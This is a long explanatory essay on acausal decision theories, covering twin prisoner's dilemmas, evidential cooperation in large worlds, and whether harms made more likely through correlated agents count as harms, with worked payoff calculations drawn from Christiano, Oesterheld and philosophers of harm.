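# Harm through acausal influence: how much it should matter to agents who follow acausal decision theories

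## How can a choice influence agents it cannot affect causally?

Acausal influence occurs when one agent's choice makes a similar choice by a separate agent more likely, or settles it outright, without causing it. In decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, theorists usually evaluate an act by what it causes. Some think an act also matters because it can reveal or fix what similar agents do, even agents so far away that no signal could ever pass between them. Any theory of choice that counts this influence is an acausal decision theory.

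Accepting such a theory is morally awkward, because if an agent's choice makes distant agents more likely to choose the same way, then choosing badly makes them more likely to choose badly, and some of what they do will hurt others. How much that harm should matter to the agent depends on how the influence is supposed to work, and many philosophers doubt that it should matter at all.

### The dilemma against a copy

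The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly, although both do worse when both act that way. To cooperate is to accept a cost so that the other player gains more. To defect is to keep the benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, pit an agent against her psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and face these payoffs:

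| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | You $1,000,000, twin $1,000,000 | You $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| You defect | You $1,001,000, twin $0 | You $1,000, twin $1,000 |

Suppose you care only about your own money. If the twin cooperates, defecting gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If the twin defects, defecting gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. Defecting leaves you $1,000 better off either way, so it dominates cooperating. The twin can reason the same way, so you both defect and get $1,000 each.

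If the twin is an exact copy of you, the same deterministic program running on the same inputs, two of the four cells can no longer occur. To collect $1,001,000, you would have to decide differently from a system that goes through every step of your reasoning and reaches the same decision. Changing your mind at the last second doesn't help, because the copy changes its mind too. (A coin flip in your room might break the match, but then the inputs differ and the copy is no longer exact in the relevant sense.) Either you both get a million dollars or you both get a thousand.

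People who disagree about the dominance argument accept its arithmetic but dispute whether you should compare two cells in the same column of the payoff table when you know that one of them is impossible.

### Three ways to evaluate the choice

Causal and evidential decision theory both tell an agent to maximise expected utility, an average of how good the outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Let K stand for a full description of everything the agent's act cannot causally affect, which here comes down to what the copy does. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of K given the act:

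EU(act) = Σ P(K | act) × U(K and act)

Causal decision theory, in one of the versions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, uses the plain probability of K:

EU(act) = Σ P(K) × U(K and act)

For an evidential decision theorist, cooperating with an exact copy is worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000, because each act is conclusive evidence that the copy does the same. A causal decision theorist assigns a probability p to the copy cooperating and holds p fixed while comparing the options. Cooperating is then worth p × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p.

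Followers of functional decision theory, a newer theory, treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that other physical systems may also compute. They ask which output would have the best results everywhere the function runs. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarizes this as "Choose the way you would like all instances of your decision function to behave." Formally, the agent computes expected utility after setting the function's output, whereas a causal decision theorist would set only her own bodily movement. The copy's choice depends on the same function, so setting the output changes that choice too, and the agent cooperates.

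Evidential and functional decision theorists therefore agree about cooperating with the copy, but for different reasons. Evidential decision theorists treat cooperating as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Functional decision theorists think both choices depend on one computation, just as the outputs of two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both depend on what 6288 + 1048 comes to. As Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, the functional theory has a large gap because there is no general method for working out what depends on a given function. The answer is obvious for an exact copy, but not for a stranger who thinks somewhat like you.

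### How strong is the influence?

Most agents are not exact copies of one another, so the influence needs a measure. Let

C = P(they cooperate if I cooperate) − P(they cooperate if I defect)

An evidential decision theorist reads the "if" as ordinary conditional probability, and a functional decision theorist reads it as "if my decision function gave this output". C is 1 for an exact copy of you and 0 for someone whose choice has nothing to do with yours. It can differ from one decision to the next, so two people may be closely correlated on one question and unrelated on another.

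Suppose the other player is a near-copy who split off from you a year ago and has had different experiences since. You think there is a 90% chance that she cooperates if you do, and a 20% chance that she cooperates if you defect, so C is 0.7. With the payoffs above, cooperating still has a far higher expected value, at 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. Defecting is worth 0.2 × $1,000,000 plus the sure $1,000, or $201,000.

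A far less accurate copy would also be enough. The gain from cooperating is C × $1,000,000 and the cost is $1,000, so cooperating is worthwhile whenever C exceeds 0.001. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derived the same threshold in another form: the other player has to match your choice, on average, more than 50.05% of the time. The threshold is this low because cooperating gives the other player 1,000 times what it costs you. If it gave them only twice what it cost you, C would have to exceed 0.5, and few pairs of real people are likely to reach that level.

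Adding players again lowers the acausal influence needed to justify cooperating. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) adapts a letter game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect). A C gives each of the other nineteen $2, and a D gives the writer $5. If all twenty cooperate, each gets $38; if all defect, each gets $5. A selfish player who accepts acausal influence should cooperate if choosing C rather than D raises the other players' probability of choosing C by more than 5/38 on average, or about 0.13.

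Information can remove this influence. In a variation by Oesterheld, a postal worker with an excellent record of forecasting replies tells you on your way to post the letter that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Your own choice is now almost no further evidence about what the others will do, so C drops to nearly zero and you may as well defect. But the postal worker tells everyone something similar, so nearly everyone defects and the group ends up far poorer than if he had kept quiet. An updateless agent chooses the response it would have committed to before receiving the information, instead of the one that looks best afterwards. It therefore cooperates whatever the postal worker says, and its choice remains evidence about other updateless agents who hear the same kind of forecast.

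### Which correlations count?

An obvious worry is that this reasoning would justify superstition, since people's acts correlate with many things that give them no good reason to act differently. The standard example is the smoking lesion. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. Of the people with the lesion, 99% get lung cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding a fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000.

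The smoking lesion problem looks just like the copy dilemma in structure. Both involve a small sure gain and a large prize that depends on something the agent cannot causally affect. A simple evidential decision theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Most people find this absurd, because she either has the lesion or she doesn't, and abstaining won't change that.

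Defenders of evidential decision theory reply with the tickle defence. If the lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to, the agent can notice this urge (the "tickle") before she decides. The urge is evidence that she has the lesion, but smoking adds no further evidence, because among people who feel the same urge, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who resist. She therefore has no reason to abstain. Oesterheld compares this to a wet lawn, which is no longer evidence of rain once you know the sprinkler was on.

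I don't think the tickle defence settles the matter, for two reasons.

This argument only works for agents who can observe whatever is pushing them towards a choice, and real agents often can't. It may also prove too much. Yudkowsky and Soares note that agents who follow the version of evidential decision theory that recommends smoking for this reason also give up the million in Newcomb's problem, which has the same structure as the copy dilemma. An agent who can see every influence on her decision learns nothing from the decision itself, so she no longer has an evidential reason to cooperate either.

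Functional decision theory gives a more direct answer, which is that a copy's choice depends on the function the agent is computing and a lesion does not. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. Painting one green would leave the other pink, but their answers to the same sum have to agree as long as both work properly. Oesterheld similarly distinguishes correlations that come from a gene acting on a decision from correlations that come from two agents deciding in the same way. He adds that if you do something only for a certain reason, your doing it tells you nothing about people who don't know or care about that reason, which considerably shrinks the set of correlated agents. For example, someone who cooperates because of an argument about acausal influence learns little about what people who dismiss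 the argument will do.

### Why many philosophers reject the idea

In Newcomb's problem, you can take only a closed box, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because the prediction is already made. Lewis argued that this puzzle and the prisoner's dilemma are the same problem, with the other prisoner in the role of the predictor. He would defect however alike the two players were, and however certain they were of deciding alike, because his choice would not causally affect the other player's.

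Causal decision theorists see cooperating with a twin as what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls auspicious but not efficacious, meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does not help produce it. The usual objection is that people who take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that anyone who finds a million dollars in the closed box could have had another thousand by taking both boxes.

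Many philosophers agree with them. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of respondents accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31.2% towards taking one. The gap was much wider among the 48 decision theorists, of whom 73% took both boxes and 21% took one (*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*). The survey asked about a predictor, and some people who take both boxes might still hesitate to defect against an exact copy. Still, acausal decision theories are a minority position among decision theorists.

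For a causal decision theorist, the moral question about acausal influence hardly arises, because she treats what distant copies do as fixed regardless of her choice. A partial exception is someone who learns today that copies of her will be made tomorrow. She can commit herself now to cooperating, which causes the copies to cooperate. But as Oesterheld points out, this commitment doesn't influence agents who aren't descended from her, and those are nearly all the agents that matter in what follows.

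### Why the size of the universe matters

On Earth, acausal influence is probably a minor consideration. People usually have better evidence about what others will do than their own choices provide, and ordinary causal effects are larger. This changes if the universe is large enough for intelligent life to have arisen a great many times. Space extends beyond what telescopes can see, and several theories in physics imply that it goes on for an enormous distance, perhaps without end. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics adds a vast number of branches in which history went differently. No measurement could show that the universe is infinite, but the argument doesn't depend on its being infinite.

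In a universe like that there may be exact copies of any given person, and there would be far more agents who reason in a similar way about some questions. In Oesterheld's example, 99.99% of agents are not correlated with you at all on the decision whether to cooperate. If the remainder still comes to a billion agents, and your cooperating makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, you should expect ten million more cooperators. The 1% is an assumption, and nobody has a way of measuring it. But the example shows that a value of C too small to matter between two players can matter a great deal across a population, which is why the later arguments depend on sums over many players.

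Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that agents in a very large universe benefit one another's values because doing so is evidence that similar agents do the same. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, describes the result as gains from trade between agents with no causal contact. In an example from Oesterheld, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little suffering is left. She can remove a bit more of it, which she values at 1, or help build a happy society full of art and science, which agents elsewhere with other values would rate at 100. Far away, someone who cares about art lives among plenty of it, but also among a great deal of misery that she could easily relieve. If the two think alike, the first one's decision to help build the society is evidence that the second relieves the misery, and both get more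 of what they want. They don't have to find each other, and the agents who receive help need not be the ones who give it, though everyone involved needs some workable compromise among their values. An agent who is indifferent to places it will never see gains nothing from the scheme. ECL also requires C to be positive between agents who want different things, which the case of the exact copy does not establish.

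## What would it mean to harm someone through acausal influence?

Correlated agents are more likely to make a given choice if you make it. If cooperating makes them more likely to cooperate, then dumping waste in a river makes them more likely to dump waste in theirs. Writers on acausal decision theories don't seem to have settled on a term for the resulting losses. Here, direct harm means losses from the acts that your choice makes more likely in correlated agents. It excludes both the gains from cooperation that you forgo and the damage that your waste does to your own river, which is ordinary harm.

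The measure C from the previous section also applies here, with the harmful act in place of cooperation. If L is the loss when a correlated agent commits the act, the expected direct harm is the sum of C × L over all correlated agents. For example, if a thousand factory owners on separate rivers are each 2 percentage points more likely to dump waste given that you do, you should expect 20 more polluted rivers.

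### Harms and forgone gains

Payoff tables don't distinguish direct harm from forgone gains. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, two cooperators get $1,000,000 each and two defectors get $1,000 each. These numbers could describe a case in which both players start with nothing and each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000. If you defect, your copy does too, and you miss out on the $1,000,000 gift.

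Suppose instead that each player starts with a million in the bank, and defecting earns the defector $1,000 and wipes out the other player's account. Every cell of the table stays the same, but your copy's defection now destroys money you already had. A player who maximises expected money has no reason to treat the two stories differently. Most people would, because they think taking something from a person is worse than not giving it to her. In an example from *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022), Robin is worse off if Batman doesn't give him a new set of golf clubs, but Batman hasn't harmed him.

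### Who loses?

Sometimes the act harms the correlated agents themselves. Suppose an engineer volunteers to enter a leaking reactor, which makes engineers like her on other planets more likely to volunteer for similar repairs. Some of them die, and their deaths are direct harm even if the repairs save far more people.

A choice can also set back the chooser's own values, because people who reason alike may want different things. For example, if a conservationist decides that her cause justifies sabotage and wrecks a logging company's machines, a logger elsewhere who thinks about ends and means as she does is more likely to burn down a protected forest. The extreme case is an evil twin, an agent that decides as the chooser does but has roughly opposite goals.

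Acausal influence can harm third parties who had no part in the decision. When a factory owner saves money by letting solvent into a river, similar owners elsewhere become more likely to do the same, and the villagers downstream of them fall ill. Cooperation can also harm third parties, if two players in a three-player game help each other in ways that leave the third worse off.

People may also suffer because someone has predicted what an agent would do. For example, pirates might seize a company's ship because they predict that the company would pay a ransom for the crew. They would have left the ship alone if they had expected the company to refuse.

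The pirates face a different decision from the company's, but their forecast of the company's decision matches it. Suppose a raid costs them $1 million and a ransom brings in $10 million, so they expect to profit from raiding whenever they think the chance of payment is above 10%. Once they have the crew, refusing to pay can't prevent the raid, so a causal decision theorist who cares enough about the sailors will pay (setting aside any effect on later raids). An acausal decision theorist also considers that, if a hundred companies reason alike, one company's paying is evidence that pirates expect all of them to pay.

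Refusing to pay ransom also harms people. Suppose that if all hundred companies would pay, pirates seize a hundred crews, who come home after months in captivity. If all would refuse, pirates raid only the five companies they misjudge, and those five crews die. Calling these losses direct harm stretches the definition slightly, because it must also cover the acts of predictors such as the pirates, not just those of correlated agents.

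### Harm compared with what?

To call something a loss, you need a baseline, meaning a situation to compare it with. Suppose you and an exact copy of you are farmers on different planets, each upstream of a village. Each river carries 100 units of water, and each of you can draw 10, 40 or 70 units. You draw 40, so your copy does too, and the village below her gets 60. Whether this harms the village depends on the baseline:

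| Baseline | Village's water at the baseline | Change when you both draw 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You both draw 10 | 90 | −30 |
| You both draw 70 | 30 | +30 |
| Last year's supply | 60 | 0 |

The philosopher Alastair Norcross thinks this problem affects all harm. On his view, the basic facts are only that an act leads to a worse world than one alternative and a better world than another, and conversational context determines which alternative people mean when they call the act harmful. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him. Other philosophers choose a baseline that doesn't depend on what the agent would otherwise have done. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a historical baseline, which in the table would be something like last year's supply. Another possible baseline is an absolute standard. If people need 80 units to stay healthy, the villagers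 are badly off with 60, whatever the farmers' other options were.

Acausal influence makes the baseline harder to choose, because changing what you do also changes what you should expect many other agents to do. A world where you did nothing is one where correlated agents probably did nothing either. For direct harm, the most useful baseline is one where the correlated agents neither perform the act in question nor do anyone a new favour. Against this baseline, the wiped-out bank account is a harm and the missing gift is a forgone gain. The baseline is a convention, though, and someone who thinks the villagers are owed 90 units will reasonably call the farmers' 40 a harm even if the alternative was 70.

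The baseline doesn't affect comparisons between options. Drawing 40 leaves the distant village 30 units better off than drawing 70, whichever row of the table you use as the baseline. The baseline matters only to someone who gives harms more weight than forgone benefits of the same size.

### Does the agent do this harm?

Suppose a factory owner whose decisions correlate with yours poisons a river, and people fall ill. He has plainly harmed them, but whether you have too depends on what it is to harm someone. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* sets out the two most prominent accounts. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if she would have been better off had it not occurred. On the causal account, an event harms someone if it causes her to be in a bad state.

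Harman (2009), in *Harming as Causing Harm*, defends a causal view on which you harm someone if you cause him pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. She thinks there is always a strong moral reason against harming someone, and that benefiting the victim more than you harm him isn't enough by itself to justify it, though preventing a worse harm to him can be. On her view, a surgeon who cuts you open to save your life does harm you, but permissibly. *What Is Harming?* (2021) also holds that harming someone means causing the harm, though it counts the absence of something good as a harm.

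The distant pollution seems to fall outside these views, since nothing you do causes it. But Harman assumes that if an event wouldn't have happened without your act, your act caused it. Functional decision theorists believe that an exact copy of you would have acted differently if your shared decision function had given a different output, so her assumption, taken literally, could imply that you cause what your copy does. Harman makes this assumption, though, in a discussion of pregnancies and nuclear waste, where nobody doubts that the influence is physical. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on functional decision theory, attributes the match between copies to logical rather than causal reasons. It seems more sensible to restrict Harman's assumption to ordinary cases than to conclude that you can cause events no signal from you could reach.

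However, causation may not be necessary. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) thinks that you have a moral reason against an act if it causes harm, makes a difference to whether someone suffers harm, or both. She needs both tests because an act can meet one without meeting the other. In one of her examples, Adam shoots Victor, knowing that Barney would otherwise have shot him. Adam makes no difference to whether Victor dies, but he has obviously harmed him. In another, Claire could stop Adam from shooting Victor and doesn't, so she makes a difference to whether Victor dies without killing him herself.

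In the distant river case, the causal half of Unruh's view gives you no reason to refrain from dumping. The other half gives you one if the villagers would have been better off had you refrained, which would put you in roughly Claire's position. Unruh also argues that the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing it, so this reason would presumably be weaker than your reason not to poison people yourself.

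#### Is evidence enough to make a difference?

Evidence on its own looks too weak to establish harm. *Explaining Harm* (Pitcovski 2022) describes a new wall that blocks the view from Noah's apartment and also casts a shadow. If there had been no shadow, there would have been no wall, and Noah would still have his view. A simple counterfactual test therefore implies that the shadow harms him, which is clearly wrong, because the wall explains the loss. A lot of evidential dependence is like this. Your decision and the distant owner's both come from a similar way of thinking, and yours is a sign of his just as the shadow is a sign of the blocked view.

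The claim about the shadow is a backtracking counterfactual, meaning one on which something earlier would have been different if the present were different. Philosophers usually exclude these, but Carlson, Johansson and Risberg think some modest backtracking should be allowed. Suppose Beth, who enjoys pleasant holidays, had gone to a terrible resort. Presumably she would have wanted something different just beforehand. If we insist that people's earlier preferences and decisions would have stayed the same, then most alternatives to what they actually do would have been mere mistakes.

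Modest backtracking probably doesn't reach far enough. It lets you suppose that your own mind was in a slightly different state a moment before you acted. To conclude that a near-copy who split off from you a year ago would also have chosen differently, you would have to suppose that something was different before the split. An alien who happens to reason like you may share no relevant past with you.

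Pitcovski's own account leaves more room for acausal harm. He proposes that an event harms someone if, overall, bad states obtain because it occurs, and he allows this "because" to be non-causal. If your mother wants you not to join a cult, joining one harms her by constituting the frustration of her desire, without strictly causing it. Your choice might likewise explain non-causally what your copy does, but there is equal reason to say that your copy's choice explains yours, and it's hard to see how each could explain the other. The computation you share seems to explain both choices.

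A functional decision theorist could reply that your decision settles the output of that computation, so the explanation does include you. I find this plausible for exact copies if the agent is the function, and much less plausible if the agent is a particular body that computes it. The question remains open for agents who merely resemble you, because of the gap in the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge.

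Weak correlations also make it hard to identify victims. In the example of the thousand factory owners, if you dump waste, you should expect 20 more polluted rivers, but nobody could say which 20. This isn't a decisive objection, since people say that air pollution harms the public without knowing whose illness it caused. But in that case a physical process connects the chimney to the patients.

Harm that comes from being predicted fits the causal account better. If the pirates learned from a company's past ransom payments that it would pay again, those payments helped to cause the raid. But the company's decision to pay this time can't have caused a raid that has already happened. If distant predictors forecast an agent's choice only by reasoning about minds like the agent's, nothing the agent did caused the forecast.

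### Evidence and collective action

Consequentialists judge acts by how good the outcomes are, so they don't have to decide who did the harm. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (2024), an article in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, works out what they should conclude about large groups if they accept evidential decision theory. Let V(W) be the value of a possible world W. An act A is right if, for every alternative B,

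Σ V(W) × P(W | A) ≥ Σ V(W) × P(W | B)

where each sum runs over all possible worlds. The causal version replaces P(W | A) with the probability that W would obtain if the agent did A. The probabilities can be objective ones, the ones the agent's evidence supports, or her own degrees of belief, and each reading gives a different sense of "right".

The two versions diverge when outcomes change only in large steps. Factory farms don't cut production every time one shopper buys less meat, and one vote rarely decides an election. Causal consequentialists usually reply that a small chance of making a large difference can justify the effort. Critics think the chance is often too small. The article's main example is a voter in a safe state who would have to miss a couple of hours of work to vote for Daisy, by far the better candidate. The figures come from a 2020 forecast for New Jersey, which gave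 the favourite 56 to 64% of the vote and well over a 99% chance of winning the state. A vote for Daisy there would almost certainly change nothing. Even in a swing state, one vote has about a one in ten million chance of deciding the presidential election, on an optimistic estimate.

An evidential consequentialist instead compares the probability that Daisy wins given that she votes with the probability that Daisy wins given that she abstains. People with similar backgrounds tend to vote alike, so her vote may be evidence about voters in swing states even if her own state is safe. If the correlation is strong enough, she ought to vote.

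The article mentions meat as a similar case but doesn't work it out, because there is less evidence about what a single purchase reveals or changes. The calculation would have the same form. Suppose that if you don't buy chicken, each of 200,000 similar shoppers becomes 0.1 percentage points more likely not to buy it. You should then expect about 200 more people not to buy it, which is more likely than one person's choice to push farms past a point at which they cut production. Buying chicken would involve direct harm to the birds, in addition to whatever your own purchase causes.

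The correlation is the weak point, because the tickle defence applies here too. A voter already knows that she lives in a city, went to college and prefers Daisy, and demographic statistics don't show that going to the polls would give her any further evidence. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* also cites psychological research in which people tend to judge how common a response is more accurately after researchers ask how they themselves would respond. But this may show only that knowing your own inclination is informative, not that acting on it gives you more evidence.

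The article considers the objection that polls might already give a voter so much information that her own choice adds almost none. It replies that swing states remain uncertain, and that information about other people can also show that they decide as she does. It also considers the objection that whatever brings out Daisy's supporters could bring out her opponents. If the two groups grew equally, the voter would have no more reason to vote than a causal decision theorist has. The article considers exact cancellation unlikely, which seems right, but partial cancellation would still weaken the case for voting.

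Acausal reasoning also has the odd implication that someone who reliably votes for the loser ought to vote for the worse candidate, because her vote would be evidence that the better one wins. She is anti-correlated with most voters, meaning that she is less likely to make a given choice when they make it. Most people can't be anti-correlated with most others. If one person in a group of ten is anti-correlated with the other nine, each of those nine is still correlated with eight people and anti-correlated with only one.

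Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, argues that a single leisure drive is one of the many causes of climate change, even if the climate would change without it. On his view, you have a reason not to take the drive because it makes the bad outcome "more secure", or closer to happening. This account could replace evidential reasoning for many problems on Earth, but it doesn't extend to distant correlated agents, because your drive isn't among the causes of warming on their planets.

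### Expected value and the duty not to harm

To decide what to do, an evidential consequentialist needs only the probabilities and values in the formula. Someone who accepts a special duty not to do harm also needs to know the baseline and the right theory of harming.

Suppose that by cooperating, you make it more likely that correlated agents do things which, in expectation, bring 100 units of benefit to some people and 30 units of harm to others. For a consequentialist, the total is +70. Suppose you also think harm you do matters five times as much as a benefit of the same size. If the acausal harm is something you do, the total becomes 100 − 150, or −50, and you shouldn't cooperate. If only the correlated agents do it, you can count it at its ordinary weight, and the total is +70. Changing the baseline could also bring the total back to +70, by reclassifying the 30 units as forgone gains.

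A duty could be stricter than this. Harman thinks that benefits to others generally can't justify severely harming someone. If acausal harm counted as harming in her sense, even very large gains from cooperation might not justify it. In a large enough universe, almost any choice makes some harmful act by a correlated agent slightly more likely, so a duty without exceptions would forbid almost everything. Unruh discusses a similar difficulty for ordinary causation, which she calls the paralysis problem, where everyday acts can have indirect and unpredictable effects that harm people in the far future. She argues that this problem doesn't defeat the doctrine of doing and allowing. For acausal influence, the simplest solution is to limit the special duty to harms that the agent causes. Direct harm through acausal influence would still count against an act, but no more heavily than any other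 bad outcome that the agent could have made less likely.

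## How do the harms compare with the benefits when both are counted impartially?

Even if direct harm counts no more heavily than other bad outcomes, an agent still shouldn't cooperate if the harm outweighs the benefits. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worked through a case in *Three reasons to cooperate*, a December 2022 post about when someone should cooperate with a stranger from another civilization. He doesn't discuss direct harm separately, but his calculations include the people who die because correlated agents cooperate, so they can also be used to compare the harm with the benefit.

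### One game between strangers

Two civilizations see each other through a wormhole. They have never met, and after today they never will again. One person from each plays a single prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates dies with probability 1%. If a player defects, the other player dies with probability 2%. Adding the risks together (which is very slightly inaccurate, since nobody dies twice), your chance of dying is:

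| | They cooperate | They defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | 1% | 3% |
| You defect | 0% | 2% |

Defecting makes you one percentage point safer whatever the other player does, but if both players defect, each is in twice as much danger as if both had cooperated. Christiano gives three reasons to cooperate anyway: kindness, correlation and reciprocity. Reciprocity depends on predictions, so the sums are easier to follow without it at first.

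Kindness means caring whether the other player survives. Let K be the value you put on their survival, where your own survival is worth 1. You might value their life for its own sake, or for the good they would go on to do. Cooperating exposes you to a 1% risk of dying and saves them from a 2% risk, so kindness alone is enough reason to cooperate if 2% × K is more than 1%, that is, if K is more than 0.5.

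Correlation is the C of the earlier examples. Cooperating here gives the other player twice what it costs you, so an evidential decision theorist who cares only about herself again needs C to exceed 0.5. Christiano adds the two reasons together:

K + C > 0.5

The simple rule favors cooperation slightly too much. If your choice makes the other player more likely to cooperate, it also makes them more likely to run the 1% risk of death that cooperators run, which matters to you if K is above zero. With this risk included, you should cooperate if K + C − (K × C)/2 > 0.5. When K and C are both 0.26, the simple rule favors cooperating but the exact one does not. The correction rarely matters in a single game, but the added risk to the other player is the direct harm in this game.

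C is hard to estimate between strangers from different civilizations. Christiano thinks it probably isn't zero but could be extremely small, because once you have watched other people play games like this, your own choice adds little evidence about what a stranger will do. So if this is the only game, someone who puts a low value on the stranger's life has almost no reason to cooperate.

### Many games at once

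Suppose that games like this one happen all over a very large universe, each between two players who meet at random. From your point of view, every player, including you, has a K and a C, and yours are both 1. Let E[C] be the average of C over all players, E[K] the average of K, and E[C × K] the average of their product.

If you cooperate, you should expect the share of players who cooperate to be higher by E[C]. Each extra cooperator saves an opponent from a 2% risk. The opponents are a random sample of all players, so on average you value their lives at E[K], and the benefit is

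2% × E[C] × E[K]

Each extra cooperator also takes on a 1% risk, and here the average value of a life can be different, because the extra cooperators are not a random sample. A player whose C is 0.1 is ten times as likely to be among them as a player whose C is 0.01. The cost is therefore

1% × E[C × K]

The harm falls on players in proportion to how closely their decisions follow yours, while the benefit goes to whoever they happen to meet. You should cooperate if 2 × E[C] × E[K] is greater than E[C × K]. Dividing both sides by E[C] gives the condition that 2 × E[K] is greater than E[C × K]/E[C], which is the average value you put on the lives of the extra cooperators. You should therefore cooperate unless, on average, you value the people harmed more than twice as much as the people who benefit.

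Another way to write the rule uses the covariance of C and K, which is E[C × K] − E[C] × E[K]. It is positive if the players you care about tend to be the ones who decide as you do. The condition for cooperating becomes

Cov(C, K) < E[C] × E[K]

If cooperating gives the opponent X times what the cooperator gives up, instead of twice as much, the right-hand side is (X − 1) × E[C] × E[K].

Multiplying every C by the same number changes both sides equally, so in a large enough universe, a low average C is not a reason against cooperating. The comparison depends on how unevenly C is distributed and whether it is highest for the people you care about. Oesterheld illustrates this with n perfectly correlated agents, each of whom cares only about its own goals. Each can produce some amount of value for itself or a different amount for each of k agents picked at random. C is 1 for every agent, so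 the covariance is zero, and all of them do better by helping others whenever the total benefit to the k recipients is more than the helper gives up.

How large does the universe have to be? Your own entry in the averages has K = C = 1, which pushes the covariance up. Take an egoist whose choice correlates with nobody else's, in a universe of a million players. All three averages are then one in a million, and the cost of cooperating is 500,000 times the benefit. Christiano doesn't calculate where the balance tips, but his sums give an answer. If there are N other players and all of them have the same small C and the same small K, you should cooperate when, approximately,

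2 × (C + K) + N × C × K > 1

With few players, the second term is negligible, so this reduces to the one-game rule. If C and K are both 0.001, the second term becomes the larger one at about a million players.

### Counting every life equally

An evaluator who values all lives equally sets K to 1 for everyone. E[C × K] is then the same as E[C], so the cost is 1% × E[C] and the benefit is 2% × E[C]. The harm is half the benefit for any positive average C. Here are three values of C in a universe of a million players, as an illustration and not an estimate of anything real:

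| Average C | Extra cooperators | Extra cooperators who die | Opponents saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.011 | 11,000 | 110 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

If the average C is 0.011 and you cooperate, you should expect 110 more cooperators to die and 220 people to survive who would otherwise have died. The deaths are direct harm to the correlated agents themselves, like the deaths of the engineers who volunteer to enter leaking reactors. A stronger correlation increases both numbers, but the harm stays at half the benefit. This follows from Christiano's model, though he doesn't make the claim himself. He concludes that impartial players may have a strong reason to cooperate with each other, even if their values are very different.

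The ratio of harm to benefit depends entirely on the payoffs. If cooperating saved the opponent from a 10% risk instead of a 2% risk, the harm would be a tenth of the benefit. Acausal influence makes an act happen more often whether or not its benefits outweigh its harms.

You should expect 220 more opponents to die if you defect than if you cooperate. If defectors create the 2% risk, perhaps by shooting through the wormhole, those deaths are also direct harm, and defecting involves twice as much direct harm as cooperating. If the 2% risk is instead a natural danger that cooperators avert, the 220 deaths are only forgone benefits. This distinction matters to someone who accepts a special duty not to do harm.

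These are all expected numbers, and very different gambles can have the same average. If the influences on different players are mostly independent, a C of 0.011 makes it nearly certain that roughly 11,000 more people cooperate. If either all the influences exist or none do, there is a 1.1% chance that your choice influences a million people's choices, with 10,000 deaths and 20,000 lives saved, and a 98.9% chance that it influences nobody's. The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* considers whether acting on small influences amounts to a Pascal's mugging, where a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates a decision. It concludes that this worry applies only in the all-or-nothing case, which it considers unlikely unless one is already very confident in causal decision theory.

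### Caring about some players more than others

Most people don't value all lives equally. Suppose you care fully about 10% of the players and not at all about the rest, so K is 1 for the favoured tenth and 0 for everyone else. E[K] is then 0.1. Write C₁ for your average influence on the favoured players and C₀ for your average influence on the others. The rule becomes

2 × 0.1 × (0.1 × C₁ + 0.9 × C₀) > 0.1 × C₁

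which simplifies to C₀ > 4/9 × C₁. Cooperating pays only if your influence on people you don't care about is more than 4/9 of your influence on people you do.

For example, let C₁ be 0.02 and C₀ be 0.01. The average is 0.011, so there are again 11,000 more cooperators, 110 more of them die, and 220 opponents survive. Of the extra cooperators, 2,000 are people you care about, and 20 of those die. A tenth of the opponents saved, or 22, are also people you care about. You therefore count a net gain of two lives, while an impartial evaluator counts a net gain of 110. If C₀ were 0.008, 20 people you care about would die and about 18 would be saved, so you should defect, even though cooperating would still save twice as many people overall as it killed.

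The 4/9 depends on the size of the favoured group and on the payoffs. This table gives the lowest ratio of C₀ to C₁ at which cooperating breaks even:

| Share of players you care about | Benefit is 2 times the cost | Benefit is 10 times the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.29 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Someone who cares about half of all players should cooperate even at the lower payoff if she has any influence on the other half. If she cares about only 1% of players, she should cooperate only if her influence is fairly even or the payoff is much higher.

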